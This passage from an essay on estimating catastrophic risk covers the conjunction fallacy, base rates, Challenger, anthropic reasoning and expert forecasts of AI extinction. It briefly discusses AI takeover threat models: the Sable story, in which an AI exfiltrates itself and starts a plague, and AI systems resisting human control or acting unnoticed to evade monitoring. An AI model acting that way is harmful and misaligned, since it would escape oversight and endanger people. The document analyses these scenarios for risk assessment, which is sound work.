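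The physicist Pierre Duhem described this logical problem a century earlier. Stanford's *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his discussion of light, which physicists took to be either a stream of projectiles or a wave in some medium. Duhem pointed out that disproving one of these theories doesn't prove the other, as it would with two contradictory theorems in geometry, because light might be something else altogether. Quantum theory later gave an account that matched neither. Someone who refutes four routes to extinction and concludes that we are safe is making the inference Duhem warned against, unless they can also show that no other route exists.

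Chakravartty accepts that scientists miss alternatives and thinks this should surprise no one, but he argues that we can still trust parts of a theory. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but all of them believed in negative charge and could use it to control things in experiments. He argues that when people have such detailed causal knowledge of a property, that part of the theory is likely to survive when the rest is replaced. He calls Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives a red herring because philosophers who trust science already needed this answer to the pessimistic induction. Magnus (2009) disagrees, arguing that unconceived alternatives help to explain why science falls short when it does.

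If Chakravartty is right, Stanford's argument is a problem for only some reassurances about catastrophe. The case against atmospheric ignition relied on the balance between energy gained and energy lost, which physicists understood well and could measure. A new theory of the nucleus would probably not have changed most of that case. A list of ways an AI might kill people isn't based on a comparable principle.

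Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, objects that Stanford's induction treats all theories alike. Scientists are more likely to detect existing rivals to some theories than to others, depending on factors such as how long they have accepted the theory and how their community is organised. Darwin's case may therefore be weak evidence about a theory that thousands of specialists have been trying to overturn for a century. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, defends the related criticism that individual scientists can fail to think of an alternative without science as a whole failing to do so. Both objections are more reassuring about a long-established field with many researchers than about a technology that few people have studied for long.

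Even if Stanford is right, he has only shown that our list of possibilities is probably incomplete. The missing entries might be harmless. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity with one that Newton had not conceived of, but this did not make bridges designed with Newton's theory any less safe. There may also be safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, so unconceived alternatives are a reason to doubt confident pessimists as well as confident optimists.

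### A detailed story is less probable than a vague one

Demanding a scenario has an odd effect on the probabilities. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both are true is a case in which A is true. "A pandemic kills a billion people" must be at least as probable as "a virus escapes from a laboratory in March and causes a pandemic that kills a billion people." When a sceptic asks for details, anyone who answers has to swap the claim they believe for a less probable one.

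Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but it often seems to. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because it includes the first, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

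They also asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

Professionals made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and averaged 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47%. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and its average was more than three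 times as high. No analyst contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but people outside experiments also usually hear just one story and judge how plausible it sounds.

The wording of the question matters a good deal. In another experiment, 65% of participants gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error. Counting cases seems to help, but there are no past cases to count for catastrophes that have never happened.

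If someone justifying a fear gives no scenario, listeners may put the probability too low because they can't picture the event. A scenario may lead them to put it too high, or to think they have refuted the general claim when they have only found flaws in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a plague and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus objects that Sable's makers do no real safety testing, that the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and that nobody ever suspects an AI of causing the plague. These are fair reasons to think that Sable's story won't come true, but they count against the general claim only to the extent that other routes to catastrophe would need the same carelessness.

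Some objections might apply to many scenarios at once. If every route to takeover requires an AI to act unnoticed for months, for example, good monitoring would make all of them less likely. A sceptic therefore makes a stronger case by looking for steps that the routes share than by attacking the strangest part of one scenario.

### Asking how humanity would survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask the sceptic who demands a scenario for catastrophe to explain instead how humanity survives. They do this because they think the natural response to stories of destruction is to call them speculative, and they argue that stories of survival can be speculative too.

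Their case for the danger has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen. In a *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build such systems. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment*, powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. In *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

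Cappelen and colleagues find problems with each way catastrophe might be avoided. Technical limits may not keep AI safe, because money and talent are pouring into the field and even human-level systems might be dangerous in large enough numbers. A ban needs the whole world to agree while everyone has a reason to keep developing AI. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources or resist human control. Oversight relies on fallible people and off-switches, and would have to keep working as the systems got stronger.

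They then treat the four stories as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

The table gives five of their examples. Each percentage is the chance that a story comes true if those to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
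|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident, and they put the probability of doom at about 5% or more. Even the strong optimist's 90% confidence in every layer only just reaches the threshold for "near zero", because it gives a 0.01% chance of doom, or exactly 1 in 10,000. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of preventing doom. To bring the probability of doom below 1 in 10,000, they would have to be more than 99.95% sure that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail.

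The top and bottom rows also show how much the starting question can matter. Suppose a person gives any speculative claim a 10% chance. If asked whether each survival story will come true, they say 10% four times, which makes doom 65.6%. If asked instead whether each layer will fail, they again say 10% four times, which makes doom 0.01%. The answers differ by a factor of 6,561, although the questions are about the same four events. The person has contradicted themselves, because the chances that a layer works and that it fails must add up to 100%. Reversing the burden of proof is a good way to expose this kind of mistake, but it gives no new evidence about which answer is nearer the truth.

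An incomplete list of destruction stories makes doom look less probable than it is, while an incomplete list of survival stories makes it look more probable. For example, adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's estimate of doom from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an extra category of "other survival stories". They also mention some odd cases, such as rival AIs locked in a stable conflict, which they count as a kind of oversight.

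The 5% also covers a much longer period than most forecasts do. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and by doom they mean extinction, near-extinction, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A 5% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 0.17% per century, which is low but still 17 times the threshold for near zero. They think many of their challenges also apply to shorter periods, but the worry that small risks will add up is much weaker for a period of decades.

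### Ord's 1 in 30 for risks nobody has foreseen

A person who thinks the lack of a mechanism matters little might give a sizeable probability to dangers that nobody can name. Ord does this in *The Precipice* (2020). In his table of existential risks for the next hundred years, he puts "unforeseen" risks of human origin at 1 in 30, which is the same as his figure for engineered pandemics and more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war.

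Ord supports this view with a historical comparison. If someone had asked the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission or built an electronic computer. Ord sees no sign that people have slowed down in discovering or creating such risks, and humanity's power is still growing fast. He therefore expects this century to bring dangers nobody has listed, and thinks some could be serious.

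This is a good argument that new dangers will appear, but a much weaker guide to how often such dangers end in catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe depends on both. For example, a two-in-three chance that some grave unforeseen danger arises, with a 1 in 20 chance that it destroys us, gives a risk of 1 in 30. If we change the 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, the risk is 1 in 300, and we can't tell which to use from the comparison with 1930. History doesn't help much either. Humanity would have about a 97% chance of surviving a century with a 1 in 30 risk and a 99.99% chance with a 1 in 10,000 risk, so our survival is almost equally good evidence for both.

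Ord says his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which would put this one between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. That range seems too narrow for a risk with no description. But it is hard to justify a figure below 1 in 10,000. To go that low, someone who accepts the two-in-three chance of a grave new danger would have to think that humanity's chance of failing to survive it was under 1 in 6,667.

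### Whether this would justify fearing anything

The obvious objection is that if we don't need a mechanism, we can be afraid of anything, even a new breakfast cereal, because nobody can list all its consequences. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. People grew crops for thousands of years without understanding biochemistry, and they live under institutions that nobody designed or fully understands. If our ignorance of how something works were enough to make it dangerous, we should have been afraid of farming too.

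On this view, a missing scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe, but by less than people suppose. Someone who gives a danger more than a tiny probability still needs a general reason for concern, independent of the fact that nobody can rule the danger out.

A good reason of this kind is something we would expect to be more common in dangerous things than in safe ones. This follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that people lack a full understanding of 95% of the inventions that turn out disastrously and 90% of those that don't. Learning that nobody fully understands a new invention then multiplies the odds of disaster by only 1.06. Finding a feature that is present in half of the disastrous inventions and one in twenty of the others would raise the odds tenfold, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 100. These numbers are made up, and for real technologies we would have to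 estimate them from few cases.

An opponent's rating is a strong reason by this standard, since highly rated players win far more often than others. So is finding that a new virus belongs to a family that has caused pandemics. Hansson's worm, which would spread everywhere and could never be recalled, has features that most harmless products lack. Stanford's argument does not meet the standard on its own, because unconceived alternatives could exist for cereal as easily as for AI. It is a reason not to be reassured by an incomplete list, but we need some other reason to worry in the first place.

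The same test limits how we can use Ord's figure. His reasons for concern apply to this century's technology as a whole, not to any particular part of it. If a thousand major inventions shared the 1 in 30 risk equally, each would have a risk of about 1 in 30,000. A person can therefore accept Ord's estimate and still give a near-zero probability of catastrophe to almost any single invention, until they find something that sets it apart.

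## The view that base rates should set the number

Dividing Ord's 1 in 30 among a thousand inventions is a crude form of counting. Some people think counting is the best guide we have, so they would start from a base rate whether or not anyone can describe a mechanism. Insurers, for example, don't need to know which cable in a house will overheat, because they know how many houses of that age burn each year.

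The count is usually zero for global catastrophes. Ten safe trials and ten million safe trials both give an observed frequency of zero, though ten million are far more reassuring. Statisticians have two simple rules for turning such a record into a number.

### What a clean record is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the older rule in the 18th century. Suppose something has the same unknown chance *p* of disaster each time we try it, and before the first trial we think every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. We can picture this by throwing a marker ball at random onto a line one metre long and letting *p* be its distance in metres from the left end. We then throw another ball for each trial, and a ball that lands left of the marker is a disaster.

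After *n* safe trials, the marker lies to the left of all the other balls. The next trial is a disaster only if the new ball lands to the left of the marker, and therefore of everything else. There are then *n* + 2 balls on the line. The newest is as likely as any other to be the leftmost, so the chance of disaster is 1/(*n* + 2). Calculus gives the same answer. We divide the probability of *n* safe trials followed by a disaster by the probability of *n* safe trials:

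∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. If *s* of the *n* trials were disasters, the formula becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The other rule, the "rule of three", gives an upper bound. If the chance of harm in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, we can be 95% confident that it causes seizures in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true chance were any higher, we would see no seizures in 3,000 patients less than 5% of the time.

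Both rules assume that the chance stays the same from trial to trial, that the trials are independent, and that we would notice any disaster. Laplace's rule also needs the even spread over values of *p*, which is a strong assumption. Before any trials, it puts the chance of disaster on the first trial at one in two, and the probability that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 at only 1 in 10,000. Laplace warns in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that counting cases gives probabilities only if the cases are equally possible, and that judging this is "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

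Anyone relying on these rules alone needs a very long record to call a risk near zero. They need about 10,000 safe trials to bring Laplace's estimate below 1 in 10,000, and about 30,000 to bring the upper bound that low.

### Twenty-four safe shuttle flights

By January 1986 NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of losing the next flight, with a 95% upper bound of about 12%. NASA's managers put the chance at 1 in 100,000. On 28 January the 25th flight, Challenger, broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. NASA attributes the accident to exhaust that leaked from a solid rocket booster and burned through the skin of the external fuel tank.

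In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman tried to find out where NASA's managers got their figure of 1 in 100,000 for the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight. He pointed out that, at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the figure, or more than 800 years of daily launches. The working engineers told Feynman the chance was roughly 1 in 100.

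The flight record alone could hardly have settled this disagreement, because a short run of successes is weak evidence for distinguishing a small risk from a tiny one. The chance of 24 safe flights was 99.98% if the managers were right and 79% if the engineers were right, so the clean record favoured the managers by a factor of only about 1.3. Once the 25th flight failed, the evidence favoured the engineers by a factor of nearly 800.

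Feynman also thought NASA had disregarded the most useful part of the shuttle's record, its troubles and near failures. He agreed that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, engineers would have seen only perfect flights, which could give them only an upper bound on the risk. But if the risk were larger, some flights should show these problems, and some did. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. Officials noted that the erosion on one flight had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, just as a bridge has no safety factor if its expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through. He compared relying on past success to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

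The shuttle had flown 135 missions by 2011, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*, and NASA lost a second crew when Columbia broke apart on re-entry in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

Laplace's rule did better than either group. According to a news report on collectSPACE, NASA's safety office looked back over the whole programme and put the risk at 1 in 10 on each of the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last. That is two and a half times Laplace's 1 in 26 and just inside the 12% bound. But the rule did well partly because the shuttle happened to be very dangerous. It would have given the same 1 in 26 for a new airliner after 24 safe flights, which would have been far too high.

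The shuttle's risk also didn't stay constant. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes of risk. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after accidents exposed those causes, and sometimes rose again. For example, a change in how workers applied foam to the fuel tank made debris strike the shuttle more often. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that this raised the overall risk of losing a crew by about 80%. Averaging over all the earlier flights would have missed this increase.

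### Causes that nobody has listed

The best argument for using base rates is that a record includes disasters from every cause, even causes nobody understood beforehand. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of known risks would have predicted. For the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the ratio was about ten.

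Benjamin and colleagues found a similar gap for nuclear power. A major American safety study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's commercial reactors had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. They say the earlier analyses did not cover inadequate control-room instruments, which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, or operator errors, which set off the one at Chernobyl. Three accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, but anyone who counted them would have included both causes without having to think of them.

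Counting can also put a number on kinds of disaster that have never happened. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this at Bletchley Park, where they were breaking German ciphers. The Good–Turing estimate is that the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is roughly

*N*₁/*N*,

where *N* is the number of past events and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

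Suppose a region has recorded 20 disasters in a century: eight floods, five storms, three earthquakes, two epidemics, one volcanic eruption and one explosion at a chemical plant. Two kinds appear only once, so the chance that the next disaster is of a new kind is about 2/20, or 10%. The region has a disaster every five years on average, so a new kind should occur about once every 50 years.

We can see why this works by hiding one of the 20 records at random. The hidden disaster is of a kind missing from the other 19 only if it is the eruption or the explosion, and the chance of that is 2 in 20. If future disasters come from the same mixture as past ones, the chance that the next disaster is of a kind missing from the whole record should be about the same. We can estimate this chance without guessing what the new kind will be. Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives gives us reason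 to think our list of dangers is incomplete, and the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is missing.

Feynman made a similar estimate for the shuttle's main engines. In about 250,000 seconds of running, they had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, though he gave no mechanism for it. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that rate comes to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers had put the chance of an engine failure from all causes at 1 in 100,000.

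The Good–Turing estimate depends on how we sort the events into kinds. If one of the region's eight floods was a burst dam and we count it separately, three kinds appear only once and the estimate rises to 15%. If we group the eruption with the earthquakes, it falls to 5%. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad a new kind of disaster would be. None of the 20 disasters in the example ended civilisation, so a 10% chance of a new kind does not imply a 10% chance of one that would. We can't apply the formula directly to human extinctions, because there have been none to sort.

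### What humanity's survival shows

Humanity does have a long record of survival, which *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. That record reflects all natural hazards together, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and hazards we don't know about.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate *μ* per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been 10%, which gives a tighter bound but with much less confidence. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*,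 about two million years ago, the tighter bound becomes 1 in 870,000.

They then compare these bounds with other evidence, such as how often mammal species die out. The table shows some of the figures and adds the risk over a century.

| Record | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, upper bound with near certainty | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, upper bound with modest confidence | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
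| Genus *Homo*, upper bound with modest confidence | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Mammal species, highest estimate of the typical rate | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Mass extinctions, 18 in 541 million years | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 300,000 |

None of the three bounds is below 1 in 10,000 per century, so the longest record of human survival is not quite long enough, on its own, to show that the risk of natural extinction this century is near zero. The true risk may still be far below these bounds, as the rarity of mass extinctions suggests. Modern people are also harder to wipe out than their ancestors were. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in.

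### Whether survivors can trust their own record

We couldn't have found an extinction in our past, because if there had been one we wouldn't be here. Some researchers think this makes a long record of survival much less informative than it looks. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title phrase for the catastrophes we can't see in our past because they would have prevented us from existing. "Anthropic" reasoning takes into account what observers must find simply because they exist.

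Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and only a 10% chance of leaving human survivors. Over a million years, there is a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45% chance of extinction. People alive afterwards must be in one of the first two cases, so the chance that they find an eruption in their past is 5/55, or 1 in 11. If they take this as the true probability of an eruption, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the eruptions get deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

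Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could undermine their bound. They supposed that after our species appeared, it had to develop something further, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step happens by chance, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however long it usually takes. The tighter bound for our species goes from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The change is small because, if species died out quickly, the few that developed science in time would have done so early and would look back on a shorter past than ours. The bound fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

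In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) goes further and argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened here. Jill studies Earth's history, finds few eruptions and no fatal ones, and reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change what Jack concludes about eruptions. He adds that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we couldn't have had different evidence.

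Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it leaves out half the evidence. Suppose there are a million violent planets, where eruptions have a 50% chance per period, and a million calm ones, where the chance is 1 in 11. On both, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, about 1,400 violent planets and 391,000 calm ones still have life. Of these, about 540 violent planets and 38,600 calm ones have had exactly one eruption.

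Suppose the inhabitants of one of these planets find a single eruption in their past. Of the violent planets that still have life, 39% have that record, compared with 10% of the calm ones. Their planet is still much more likely to be calm, because so few violent planets still have life that calm planets with this record outnumber violent ones by about 70 to 1. Thomas calls it base-rate neglect to infer from the percentages alone that the planet is violent. Surviving for so long is strong evidence that the planet is calm, and once we include it, the observed frequency of eruptions is a good estimate of the true one. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, also concluded that the naive approach to such records is probably fine, though its author worried about disagreeing with so many smart people.

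Having only one planet complicates this argument. To use the survival of life as evidence, we have to treat our own existence as something that might not have happened, and philosophers disagree about whether and how to do that. Thomas acknowledges that his answer depends on a contested choice about when beliefs should match known chances. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that we should take into account both that a particular observer exists and that this observer, from a pool of possible ones, is the one analysing the data.

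This dispute makes little practical difference to the extinction bound, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the correction is small and Thomas thinks there should be none. The anthropic shadow would matter much more to someone who used the survival of all life on Earth to rule out events that would certainly have ended it.

### Choosing the reference class

A more serious problem is that the record covers only dangers that people actually faced. Suppose a technology has existed for *m* years and carries an extinction risk of *r* per year. The chance that humanity survives all *t* years of its history is then about

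e^(−*μt*) × e^(−*rm*).

If the technology is brand new, *m* is zero and the second factor is one, whatever the value of *r*. Two hundred thousand years of survival are then as likely if the technology is deadly as if it is harmless, so by Bayes' theorem they should not change our beliefs about it. The exception is when the same process already happens in nature, as physicists argued when they compared collisions in colliders to those caused by cosmic rays.

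For nuclear weapons *m* is 81 years, so the rule of three excludes only extinction risks above about 3.6% per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily the risk could exceed their upper bound on natural extinction risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times that bound.

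To get a base rate for something new, we have to count similar things. For the shuttle's boosters, the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might get the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A crew could be a good reason to use a different class if it led engineers to remove the faults that make rockets fail, but a crew's presence alone doesn't make a rocket safer.

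The range of answers is much wider for advanced AI. We could treat it as one more major technology. If there have been 1,000 of these and none has wiped out humanity, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 1,002. If we count 100,000 smaller inventions instead, it gives 1 in 100,002, which is near zero. But an AI more capable than people would also be a bit like a new and more capable species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. If we count four such species and assume our ancestors drove two of them extinct, the rule gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one in two.

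All these counts are invented, but accurate historical counts would not bring the estimates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 100,002 close together. Each class has something in its favour. People make and sell AI, as they do other technologies, and it didn't evolve to compete with us for food. But no earlier technology could make plans of its own. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class.

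Which reference class we should choose depends on which similarities matter, and that depends on what would cause the catastrophe. The other human species are relevant if the danger comes from competition with something more capable, but other technologies are a better guide if it comes from accidents and misuse. When we have a long record of the thing itself, we can use base rates without knowing the mechanism. For something new, we need at least a rough idea of the mechanism to decide which cases to count.

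Someone unsure which class to use can take a weighted average of them, but the most alarming class then tends to dominate the result. Someone who is 99% sure that inventions are the right comparison, and gives the remaining 1% to the other human species, ends up with a probability of at least 0.5%. To get below 1 in 10,000, they would have to give the other human species a weight of less than 1 in 5,000.

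## The view that calibrated forecasters and experts should set the number

No formula determines whether the other human species should get a weight of 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000 as a comparison for AI. Somebody has to judge that, and also how much a general reason for concern should count. Some people would leave these judgements to experts and to forecasters with good records, ask each of them for a probability, and take the median. The forecasters don't have to agree on a mechanism. One who is thinking of engineered viruses and another who is thinking of past extinctions can both answer 1%.

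We can also check a forecaster's record without following their reasoning. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, where everyone could soon see who was right. Proponents hope that whatever makes superforecasters good at those questions also helps them forecast catastrophes.

### How much pooling helps

A pooled estimate can beat most of the individual ones because some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose 80 forecasters estimate a risk, and each is typically wrong by a factor of ten in one direction or the other. We average the logarithms of their estimates, which gives the geometric mean. If *n* forecasters have a typical error σ on this logarithmic scale, and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the typical error of the average is

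σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Here σ is 1, because a factor of ten equals 1 on a base-10 log scale. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the average is wrong by a factor of only about 1.3. If ρ is 0.5, the average is wrong by a factor of about 5, and adding another thousand forecasters makes almost no difference. People who have read the same books, or who struggle with tiny numbers in the same way, share errors that averaging can't remove.

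### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a large scale in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts (another of the institute's posts swaps the last two numbers). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that about 500 people applied and that research assistants judged who counted as an expert on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. He calls the participants a convenience sample because they were people willing to spend four months on the project.

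Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the institute merged these teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants also explained their reasoning, writing more than five million words in total, and the institute paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

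The institute also wanted to reward accuracy. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, it set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. A common rule of this kind gives a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects a penalty of

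*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, so the penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. But a forecaster who believes the probability is one in a million and reports one in a thousand expects an extra penalty of only about 0.000001, so this rule gives people little reason to get tiny probabilities right.

A ten-dollar bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work hard on a forecast, and nobody would be alive to collect it for correctly predicting human extinction. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the institute scored them on how close those predictions were. If the group is accurate and well informed, a good way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer yourself.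 Karger warns that the choice of group matters, because someone predicting what a random New Yorker would say about a complex topic might do best by answering 50%, whatever they think is true.

The institute had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that were soon resolved. It offered a third of them no reward for accuracy, paid a third according to what happened, and scored the rest on how well they predicted the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both did better than the group without. This is encouraging for short-run questions, but if the superforecasters as a group are wrong about 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating the mistake and penalises them for correcting it.

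Participants with high reciprocal scores estimated lower risks. Among the top-scoring fifth of experts, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2050 was 0.08%, compared with 1.1% for the AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their higher scores may be only weak evidence of who is right.

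### The forecasts for AI extinction

The XPT's headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, and participants received no reward for accuracy on the long-run questions. The table gives the medians for human extinction caused by AI, where "extinction" includes the world's population falling below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | 0.38% (1 in 260) |
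| AI experts | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 1.1% (1 in 91) | 3% (1 in 33) |

Only the superforecasters' figure for 2030 is near zero. Their figure for 2100 is low, but it is 38 times the threshold. The steep rise between the two dates suggests that they mainly doubted that dangerous AI would come soon. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. That median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

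Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100, or 1 in 25,000. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that the experts don't exaggerate every danger. It also suggests that pooled judgement works best when people have a long record to consult, though we need it least in those cases.

Individual forecasts varied enormously around the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Seven of the 163 participants who answered gave exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Some may have been rounding down, but anyone who meant it literally broke Lindley's rule. One participant later recalled a teammate saying that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world.

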